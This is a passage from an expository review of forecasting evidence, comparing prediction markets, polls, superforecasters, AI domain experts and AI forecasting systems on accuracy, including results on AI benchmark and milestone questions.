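Neither the markets nor the polls included superforecasters, because the project moved them to separate groups at the end of each season, as Atanasov explained in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Markets give successful traders more influence by letting them accumulate money, and Atanasov said the polling formula did the same for successful forecasters by using their records.

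The two systems involved different people, who may also have had different information. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls*, removed that difference by studying 535 people randomly placed in one order-book market. Each trader had to state their own probability estimate before confirming an order, so the researchers could compare the market price with a poll of the traders who set it, on 113 yes/no questions.

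| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, weighted and extremized | 0.210 |
| Average of the price and the final row above | 0.210 |

The difference between the price and the best poll could have been luck (p = 0.15), but the average of the two beat the price on 85% of the questions (p = 0.004). Dana and colleagues concluded that the traders knew things that the price did not reflect. Some of the gain might come from extremizing rather than from extra knowledge, but not all of it, because in the first half of each question's life the stated beliefs were also better than the price at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Extremizing hardly affects that ability.

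Prices were more accurate than the beliefs just before settlement if the gap between bid and ask was small. On the fitted line in Dana and colleagues, the beliefs are as accurate as the price about three months before settlement when there is no gap, and about seven weeks before when the gap is ten points. Many AI contracts are further than that from settlement, and some have gaps that wide.

Trading was also concentrated among a few of the market's 535 members. The ten most active placed a third of the orders and the top 50 placed 60%, so a few dozen people largely set the price.

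### Superforecasters against larger crowds

In the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues tested whether a group chosen for accuracy beats a larger one by comparing four groups on the same 136 questions. Two groups traded in automated markets, one with 122 superforecasters and the other with 404 ordinary forecasters. The other two forecast in team polls, one with 139 superforecasters in ten teams of 12 to 16 and the other with 430 ordinary forecasters.

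| System | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, plain average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team poll, full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Superforecasters scored about 21% better than the larger crowds across the two systems, a gap of 0.045 with a standard error of 0.010. Polls beat the markets by 0.015 with the same standard error, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). This is weak evidence that the two systems are equal, since the data would also fit a true advantage of 0.03 for polls.

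The full formula kept only recent forecasts, weighted people mainly by past accuracy, and extremized the result. The researchers fitted its settings to the first three seasons. For ordinary teams, it used the most recent 20% of forecasts, gave the most accurate person about 16 times the weight of the median person, and extremized with an exponent of 1.5. For superforecasters, it used the most recent 73% of forecasts, gave the most accurate person about 13 times the weight of the median person, and extremized with an exponent of 1.32.

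Choosing better forecasters improved scores more than using the formula did. Replacing ordinary forecasters with superforecasters cut the plain average's score from 0.228 to 0.166. The formula cut it from 0.228 to 0.203 for ordinary forecasters and from 0.166 to 0.156 for superforecasters. A plain average of superforecasters therefore beat the formula applied to ordinary forecasters, even with three seasons of data for fitting its weights. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, as their probabilities were no better calibrated than the larger crowds'.

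Extremizing with the exponent of 1.32 also improved the score of the superforecasters' market from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the poll's 0.156. The same exponent had worked best on the previous season's automated markets, so an organiser could have chosen it in advance. The sluggish formula and limited play money may have kept these prices too close to 50%, so the result does not justify extremizing Polymarket prices.

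The comparison may overstate a selected group's advantage over an open market for three reasons. The project had removed the best forecasters from the ordinary crowd every year, whereas successful traders on a public exchange stay and have more money to bet with. About 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new that season. Superforecasters worked with other superforecasters and could attend expenses-paid workshops, so some of their advantage may have come from practice, motivation and better teammates rather than selection.

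The researchers didn't randomly assign superforecasters to the market or the polls. Of the 107 who had been superforecasters the season before, 85 chose the polls, while the market consisted mostly of newly promoted traders. Experienced superforecasters had outscored new ones in the third season, so the polls' small advantage may be partly because they had more experienced superforecasters.

Atanasov and colleagues also tested whether polls or markets are better at finding good forecasters. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls. It was lower in markets, at 0.20, probably because one large bet can determine a trader's profit. The best traders still did as well as people promoted from polls once both groups forecast in superforecaster teams, though only 21 people in those teams had come from markets.

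### Did amateurs beat analysts with classified information?

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. The evidence for this claim is weaker than its popularity suggests. If it is true, company insiders might not have much of an edge in forecasting AI either.

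The main study is a 2016 working paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and three colleagues. It compares the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market in which US intelligence analysts traded. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler work for Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of the project. They report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market on 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. Ignatius's figure must have come mostly from elsewhere, because fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when his column appeared.

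Penn Today and Atanasov and colleagues both say that superforecasters beat the analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler explain that the winning forecast pooled forecasts from ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, and that nobody compared superforecasters alone with the analysts. Their correction is more credible because it goes against their commercial interest in superforecasting.

The two sides also combined their forecasts differently, the project with a weighted and extremized poll and the analysts with a market. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by the research consultancy Arb, reports that the project's forecasters and the analysts did about equally well when both used markets. The plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Arb concluded that the difference in method accounted for part of the 34.7% gap. The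 researchers had also picked the project's most accurate method after seeing the results, although they replied that several others were within 2% of it.

The analysts weren't necessarily experts on the questions they answered. According to a comment on Arb's review, a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a break from their real work.

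The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that amateurs know more than experts with secret information. It does suggest that access to secrets helps less than one might expect when the secrets don't settle the question. An intercepted call rarely reveals whether a president will still be in office in May, but an AI company's unpublished benchmark result can directly answer a question about AI capabilities.

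### Five AI specialists forecasting a year ahead

The tournament's "small" groups had more than 100 people. Atanasov and colleagues also tested smaller ones by averaging the forecasts of only some of the superforecaster teams. All ten teams together scored 0.166. Pairs of teams, with 24 to 28 people per pair, scored 0.176 on average, and every pair tested beat the full poll of ordinary forecasters.

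We can estimate a single team's score by assuming that the teams are interchangeable. The expected score of an average of *k* teams is then *A* + *B*/*k*, where *A* is the error that all the teams share. The two scores give *A* = 0.1635 and *B* = 0.025, so a single team of 12 to 16 would score about 0.19. That is still better than the ordinary forecasters' market and poll, but a team of five would probably do worse than a full team, and nobody tested one. Drawing on earlier research, Atanasov and colleagues recommend having at least five to ten people available for each question, which a team of five can manage only if no one skips questions.

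Choosing the five is a bigger problem. The tournament results support selecting people for past accuracy, not for knowledge of the subject. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend starting with thousands of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. Hanson came to a similar view while helping to run DAGGRE, a rival system in the tournament. Hanson's blog post *Wanted* attributes most of DAGGRE's value to a few dozen of its thousands of participants, who might not be the people one would have chosen by résumé.

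There are not yet enough AI milestones to select forecasters by past performance on that scale. Forecasters' scores in the tournament's polls had a season-to-season correlation of 0.38, based on more than 100 questions a season. If AI forecasters had a tenth as many questions, the standard formula for shortening a test gives a correlation of about 0.06. In practice, an organiser would have to choose specialists for their knowledge, a method the tournament did not test.

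Expertise may matter more for forecasting AI than world politics. Arb gave a 40% chance that expertise could help significantly in complex fields such as machine learning, because forecasting which new abilities will emerge requires some understanding of how the models work. It found surprisingly few studies comparing skilled forecasters with experts. Only one, an unpublished extension of another study, compared a crowd of each, and the forecasters were about 3% better.

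The tournament's questions also stayed open for less time, with a median of 82 days and half lasting between 40 and 153 days. A year-ahead forecast is therefore outside the range in which superforecasters proved themselves. The results on timing favour polls over order-book markets when settlement is months away, but those experiments compared ways of combining forecasts, so they do not show that a selected group's advantage over a crowd grows with time.

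Forecasting world politics may also build the wrong habits for forecasting AI. Many of the tournament's questions asked whether something dramatic would happen soon, such as China seizing a disputed reef, and forecasters tended to overestimate the chance. In the study by Dana and colleagues, events that traders priced at 41% to 50% early on happened only about a quarter of the time. By contrast, the expert panel that gave the 2025 Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance underestimated it. A forecaster who had learned in the tournament to bet on the status quo might underestimate how often AI milestones arrive on time.

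The result about stated beliefs may be the most useful one for five AI specialists. Combining traders' stated beliefs with the price those traders had set made forecasts more accurate, mostly in the first half of a question's life. Specialists could likewise state probabilities on thinly traded contracts that are months from settlement and average them with the price. They should expect a smaller gain, because the original one came from hundreds of people's beliefs and a formula with weights fitted on earlier data. Real-money markets may also attract better-informed traders than play-money markets, leaving less for a team to add.

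## Same-question comparisons between forecasters and live markets

The intelligence tournament's markets used play money, and its researchers decided who could trade. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people bet their own money and well-informed traders can join at any time, so prices there are harder for a small team to beat. Several organisations have compared forecasters with these prices, or with other crowd forecasts, on the same questions. Most of the questions are about interest rates, economic statistics or elections, which have fixed dates and official results.

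### Superforecasters against Polymarket

*Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares Polymarket with a panel of superforecasters from Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts and employs the paper's author, Karvetski, as a data scientist. It covers 25 interest-rate meetings of the US, euro-area, British and Japanese central banks. Each day, both the panel and Polymarket gave probabilities for a rise, a hold and a cut. Across 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159 (lower is better). Some meetings had many more days of forecasts than others, so Karvetski also averaged the scores within each meeting before averaging across meetings, which gave 0.102 for the superforecasters and 0.126 for Polymarket.

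The superforecasters also had the better score on 76% of days, but that is weak evidence of skill. Suppose a market correctly gives the likeliest outcome a 90% chance at every meeting, while a forecaster always gives it 100%. The forecaster scores better nine times out of ten but has a worse average in the long run (0.10 against 0.09 on a yes/no question). Over 25 independent meetings, the forecaster would still have a 27% chance of finishing ahead, which happens if the likeliest outcome fails at most once. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says that superforecasters held at 100% for a US rate cut in September 2025 while the market stayed in the low 90s. The cut came, but one meeting can't show whether they knew more or were overconfident.

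The 1,756 forecasts also cover only 25 outcomes, which are not independent because the four central banks often respond to the same inflation. Karvetski reports no margin of error. Even if the meetings were independent, the gap of 0.024 would be at least twice its standard error only if the standard deviation of the gap across meetings were below about 0.06. Karvetski also quotes a Financial Times report that superforecasters were beating the market in 2025, which is some outside support for the result. But Polymarket's prices are public, and the panel could look at them before forecasting. At most, the result shows that superforecasters can improve on the price, and it is little evidence of how they would do without it.

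Good Judgment ran a second test on 16 US Senate races, using forecasts from the day before the November 2026 election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, according to the company's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Those scores assume that the Democrat won Alaska, which was still undecided. If a Republican won there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

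The superforecasters' whole lead over Polymarket comes from five races, in Iowa, South Carolina, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where they gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did and the Democrat won. The five gains were probably related, because polling errors and national swings usually affect many states at once. A forecaster who correctly judged that prices were too low for Democrats in general would have gained in all five. AI contracts are related in the same way when one strong model settles several of them.

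The superforecasters might also seem to have moved before the market in Kansas. On 26 October they gave the Democrat a 52% chance, while Polymarket's odds were 38%. A week later the figures were 55% and 53%. Traders may have followed the forecasts, which Good Judgment sends to paying subscribers, or both groups may have responded to new polls.

### Economists against Kalshi

Research at the Federal Reserve is more favourable to markets. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi prices for US economic statistics since 2022 with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of professional forecasters taken shortly before each release. They turned each set of contracts into a probability distribution and used its mean and median as the market forecasts. The table shows the average error in percentage points on the day of the release.

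| Statistic | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi average | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |

Only one of these differences, for the headline-inflation median, is statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. Kalshi was never significantly worse. Its errors in forecasting interest rates about 150 days ahead were very similar to those in the New York Fed's survey of market professionals. Kalshi's most likely outcome on the day before each Fed meeting was always correct, a significant improvement on interest-rate futures. That advantage came from one meeting, in September 2024, when Kalshi traders leaned towards a half-point cut over a quarter-point one.

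These results conflict with Good Judgment's less than they seem to. Diercks and colleagues scored single-number forecasts. If the Fed cuts rates, a market that gave the cut 51% and one that gave it 99% both have zero error on this measure, but the second gets a much better Brier score. The superforecasters' lead over Polymarket came from the probabilities, so a test like this could miss it. Also, unlike the superforecasters, the economists in these surveys were not selected for accuracy in earlier tournaments.

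Diercks and colleagues also found signs that Kalshi prices somewhat overstate the chances of high inflation and high unemployment. One explanation is that traders pay extra for contracts that pay out in bad times. A team that knew this could beat the market by lowering those probabilities, without new information about the economy.

### ForecastBench and the price it shows

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main public benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions, half of them "dataset" questions that a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. The other half are "market" questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a RAND forecasting site. Metaculus and the RAND site are prediction polls and Manifold uses play money, so beating "the market" on ForecastBench means beating a mixture of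 crowd forecasts.

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters each answered the human question set once. Each market question came with a price from ten days before the forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions that have since resolved, the median superforecaster forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, better than the 0.100 for the crowd forecast on the due date. That crowd forecast was ten days newer than the price the superforecasters were shown, though they could have looked it up. When the benchmark began, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that the best AI models did only about as well as the general public and significantly worse than superforecasters.

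In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) examined how much each entrant improved on the market price. On each market question, ForecastBench subtracts the crowd forecast's squared error from the entrant's, so anyone who submits the market price on the due date scores zero. The superforecasters scored −0.017 (negative is better), with a 95% interval of −0.035 to −0.002. Dominus calculated the same score for 527 entries, nearly all AI systems.

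Some of the 527 entries would beat the price by luck, so Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, none were better than the price, and 442 were worse, so those entrants would have done better by copying it. However, the test could have missed a few entries that were better than the price. Dominus estimated each p-value by resampling an entry's questions 2,000 times, so the smallest possible value was 0.0005. Under the correction, at least six entries would have had to reach that value before any counted as better than the price.

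Two entries, a system from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017), beat the price before the correction. Dominus argues that these two can fairly be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out earlier. That argument is good for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference group from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it topped the leaderboard.

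Using the institute's published forecast files and scoring code, Dominus calculated an index score of 75.58 for the superforecasters, which matches the 75.6 on the official leaderboard. The index is 100 × (1 − the square root of the adjusted Brier score), so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The table shows scores on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Index (higher is better) |
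|---|---|
| The institute's baseline AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone submitting the shown price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price raised the baseline models' scores by about 16 points, but they used it so badly that they still scored worse than the price alone. The superforecasters also used the market price, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

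In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions. The reanalysis does not contradict this, because an AI system can match the superforecasters whether or not either adds much to the price. But the comparison could miss a real difference. Based on the published intervals, the scores of Cassi's system and the superforecasters on market questions would have to differ by about 0.024 for a test to detect it, which is more than the superforecasters' lead over the price.

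The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions. That adjustment also makes the index hard to compare over time. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters at 80.3 and the best AI at 75.8 on market questions. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, even though their forecasts were unchanged, because harder new questions had shifted the scale.

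Good Judgment objects that its forecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts, while the 2024 superforecasters mostly worked alone. The tournament evidence that team polls beat individual polls supports this objection, though the company obviously benefits from making it. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December.

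### Metaculus's professionals and the bots

Metaculus pays ten "Pro" forecasters with strong records on the site, and the median of their forecasts is close to what this reference calls a small expert team. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI bots forecast 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, then combined their forecasts into a team forecast.

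The head-to-head score compares the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. On a yes/no question where the professionals gave that outcome 50%, a bot score of −20 means the bots gave it about 41%, while a score of −1.25 means they gave it 49.4%.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
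| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in spring was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score. Metaculus reports that they still outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, and that nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. By summer, only four of the ten beat every bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In July, Good Judgment wrote that the professionals led by a large margin in every tournament, but the spring results made that claim outdated in September.

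Choosing a few bots worked better than pooling all of them. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 alone and teams of two to ten scored around −2, while much larger teams did worse. In summer, the top ten scored −0.26 and all 274 bots together scored −12.08. Mannes and colleagues found the same pattern with economists.

The professionals' edge over Metaculus's own community prediction is harder to measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses a rough scale on which an average person scores 0, a crowd 25, the best AI forecasting systems 30 and professional forecasters 35, with prediction markets somewhere between 25 and 50. Some of these numbers are guesses, so we can't tell from them whether ten professionals beat a liquid market.

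An earlier study, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), tested AI models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. The best model's Brier score of 0.135 looked better than the human crowd's 0.149, but the crowd's score came from a different set of questions, so the two are not directly comparable. The expert forecasters answered fewer than half of the questions and were significantly better than the models.

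### When forecasters beat prices

In several of these comparisons, the winner could see the loser's forecast. Good Judgment's panel could check Polymarket, ForecastBench showed superforecasters a price, and Kalshi traders could read the Bloomberg consensus before a release. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and the two teams nearly tied in 2026. Whoever forecasts second can start from the other's number and change it only with good reason. A team forecasting AI milestones has the same advantage if it consults Polymarket before it publishes, so an organiser should compare its score with the score it would have got by copying the price.

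The time left before an outcome also matters. *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) describes the newspaper's analysis of the 2026 midterm elections, in which a polling model beat Polymarket and Kalshi at almost every horizon, but the markets were better on individual races in the final days. Morris works on the winning model, so the account is not neutral, though it fits the tournament finding that polls gained most on questions far from settlement. The Senate comparison fits less well, because the superforecasters won it with one day to go. Many AI contracts have months to run, which should give a team a better chance of beating the market.

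Forecasters may have an edge even in heavily traded markets. Trading volume on a single Fed meeting has come close to 100 million on Kalshi, far more than AI markets usually attract. Good Judgment reports beating both Polymarket and interest-rate futures on central-bank decisions. Futures may be easier to beat than prediction markets, since Diercks and colleagues found that Kalshi was slightly more accurate than futures at some horizons. Thin trading makes errors in AI contracts more likely, but a team still has to know whether the price is too high or too low.

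The uncertainty of the price also matters. Dominus found that entrants did best relative to the price when it was near 50%, and half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. A team can add little on a question that is nearly settled, and a long list of such questions will make any two good forecasters look equal. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms found that crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened. That doesn't mean a price contains all the available knowledge, since a forecaster who gave every Polymarket contract its 26% base rate would also match how often events happened.

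Very little of this evidence concerns AI capabilities. None of the central-bank meetings (25), Senate races (16) or Kalshi economic releases are about AI. AI is one of 17 categories in the Metaculus tournament, so if the questions were spread evenly, the professionals answered about six on AI, and even those may not be about capabilities. One of the tournament's example questions is whether OpenAI would file to go public by March 2026, which depends on the company's finances and plans.

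### AI systems as a third contestant

AI forecasting systems now compete with teams and markets, and teams and traders can also use them. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, one of the companies competing, compares such placings to exhibition results.

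Claims of parity deserve less weight when a study tests a model on questions that have already resolved, because the model may find the answer in its training data or in a later news article. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus distrusts such results for this reason. Metaculus's own tournaments and ForecastBench avoid the problem by asking about events that have not happened yet.

De Neufville says that top human forecasters already rely on AI for research and that a model can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Good Judgment uses AI to write questions and reports but keeps people involved in its client forecasts. Traders on public exchanges can use the same systems.

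If teams and traders use similar models, their errors will overlap more. A team whose forecast is mostly an AI system's output adds little to a price that traders set with the same system. The AI's forecast may also come from the price. The Financial Times tested an AI system on Fed decisions, and it matched the market, according to Good Judgment's summary. But the system's explanations listed futures trackers and Polymarket among its main evidence, so its agreement with the market gives a team almost no new information.

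A forecaster that is less accurate than a market can still improve a combined forecast if its errors are different. AIA Forecaster scored worse than a liquid market, but the best combination of the two gave it a third of the weight. A test of whether a team adds information should therefore include an AI forecast alongside the market price.

The room for improvement on market prices may also be modest. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a market at 50%, whose traders have roughly professional skill or better, on an event that will happen. On its rough scale, the best human team scores 40 to 50. A forecaster scoring 65 would still, on average, put the probability at only 56%.

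Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasting techniques that work elsewhere break down on questions about AI progress, because both people and AI systems have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year, and AI did solve one. Some experts who spoke to Alexander don't think there is a general problem, and events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. But if human and AI forecasters both tend to underestimate progress, a small team won't catch that mistake by checking its forecast against an AI's.

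## Expert panels and superforecasters on AI questions

The comparisons with live markets include hardly any questions about AI capabilities. Most of the evidence on such questions comes from panels, in which researchers ask AI experts and superforecasters the same questions and score the answers later. The two main panels can show whether AI experts forecast AI better than skilled generalists, but not whether experts beat prediction markets, because no market was running on their questions. For two benchmarks, there is also a crowd forecast from the same months.

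### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants, from June to October 2022. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 were superforecasters recruited through Good Judgment and 80 were experts from universities, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters then joined online groups of superforecasters and experts joined groups of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. The institute next merged them into mixed teams, and in the fourth and final stage each team read another team's arguments.

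Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the institute also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and correctly predicted what other participants would forecast. The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few people changed their minds. Participants who commented on that post described teams of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, and waits of more than a week for replies. Another commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

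The experts were not representative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI, so the experts may have expected faster progress than most AI researchers did.

### Four AI results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

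| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school mathematics contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but neither group did well. Traders in the play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* at one point put the chance at 45%, but that was after an AI system had reached the silver standard in 2024.

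For the three benchmarks, the figures are presumably the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one. A well-calibrated forecaster would average 50%, because the real score should land above the middle of the forecast as often as below it. The experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%.

How strongly this counts against the forecasters depends on how closely the three results are related. If they were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would average 12% or less through bad luck less than 1% of the time. If all three always missed in the same direction and by the same amount, it would happen 12% of the time. An average of 30% or less, like the experts', would occur 12% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because better general-purpose language models raise scores on all these tests at once.

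The same problem weakens the comparison between the groups. Suppose two groups are equally skilled, but one expects faster progress. If the four questions were unrelated, one group or the other would win all four only one time in eight. If a single wave of better models determined all four outcomes, one group would win all four every time. The experts' wins on all four questions may therefore reflect little more than one correct forecast about the pace of language model progress between 2022 and 2025.

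### How experts can lead on AI and tie overall

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant.

Four of the 38 questions were about AI. If the experts had been half a standard deviation better on those four and no better on the rest, their overall lead would have been about 0.05 standard deviations. Many of the other questions were about rare events that did not happen, so everyone who gave low probabilities scored about the same on them.

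Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

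So the experts' lead on AI could come from knowledge or from a general optimism about technology that happened to suit the period. A milestone that AI experts had correctly expected to arrive late would help separate the two explanations, but none of these four fits that description.

Forecasts of scores on the MATH benchmark offer one sign that the experts had real knowledge. Google published Minerva, a model that raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50%, at around the time the first forecasts were due. Jacob Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) points out that the superforecasters' first forecasts for 2024 still put only a 5% chance on a score above 55%. The experts' forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, suspects that the experts had simply heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the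 tournament, so part of the experts' advantage lasted only a few months. A market might have responded to the news faster than the superforecasters did.

Discussion may also have reduced the experts' lead. Both groups finally predicted that the most expensive AI training run of 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. According to a commenter who looked up the details, the experts began much higher than the superforecasters and came down after the two groups talked, while the superforecasters rose only a little. The blog Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that a billion-dollar run was likely by 2025. By lowering their forecasts, the experts almost certainly made them less accurate. An organiser who wants to know what AI specialists think should therefore score the forecasts they make before meeting the superforecasters.

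### Medians and trend lines

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its 84th percentile. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, near the 3rd percentile of participants.

The institute also tested two rules that require no judgement, one predicting no change and the other extending the recent trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecasts showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but did not beat the trend. This was partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, unlike AI benchmarks. Still, the trend gives a team a second baseline besides the market price.

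Extending a trend on an AI benchmark takes some judgement. In July 2022, Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* predicted the best score on MATH a year later. The best score had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, and Steinhardt calculated that the same pace would bring it to about 85% in another year. Because scores on other benchmarks had usually jumped and then slowed, Steinhardt guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier speed, which gave 71%. The actual best score was 69.6%.

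On MMLU, the choice of starting point mattered most. The record was 67.5% and had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. Extending that trend gives a forecast of 82%. But Minerva was much better at the science questions than the record-holder, so a model with the strengths of both would already have scored about 74%. Starting from there, the same trend gives 89%. The actual result was 86.4%.

### Crowd forecasts from 2022 on the same benchmarks

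*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists as a priority tracking whether machine-learning researchers, superforecasters or prediction markets forecast near-term AI questions best. The closest available comparison from 2022 is between two crowds that forecast scores on MATH and MMLU, the Metaculus community and a group on Hypermind, a platform that offered prizes for these forecasts.

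Steinhardt and a few members of the same research group also forecast both benchmarks in a one-hour meeting. They listed considerations, looked up facts, wrote down first forecasts, discussed them and revised. They were close to a small expert team, although the final numbers were Steinhardt's own. The table compares the forecasts for 30 June 2023, including those from the simple rules.

| Forecast made in summer 2022 | MATH | MMLU |
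|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Straight-line trend | 85% | 82% |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | about 82% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were almost equally accurate, and both came far closer to the actual result than Hypermind did on MMLU. Comparing the full probability distributions, Steinhardt judged the Metaculus crowd slightly better. Averaging the two forecasts would have hardly improved accuracy because they were nearly the same.

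Steinhardt's forecast and the crowd's were similar partly because Steinhardt had looked at the crowd's. Steinhardt initially forecast 71% for MATH, then raised it to 73% after seeing that Metaculus stood at 74%. The initial 71% was closer to the result. This is only one question and the difference is small, but records like this could show whether an expert knew something the crowd didn't. This one exists only because Steinhardt published the reasoning step by step.

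The tournament asked about MATH scores in 2024 instead of 2023, and the crowd again did well. In July 2022 the Metaculus median for 2024 was 83%. The tournament's AI experts had a median of 80%, with a 5% chance of a score above 95%. They gave a 21.4% chance to the score that models reached, so that score must have been between 80% and 95%, and the crowd's 83% was probably closer to it. The experts made their final forecasts about three months after the crowd, and at least one participant had read Steinhardt's blog and cited it as a warning against underestimating progress.

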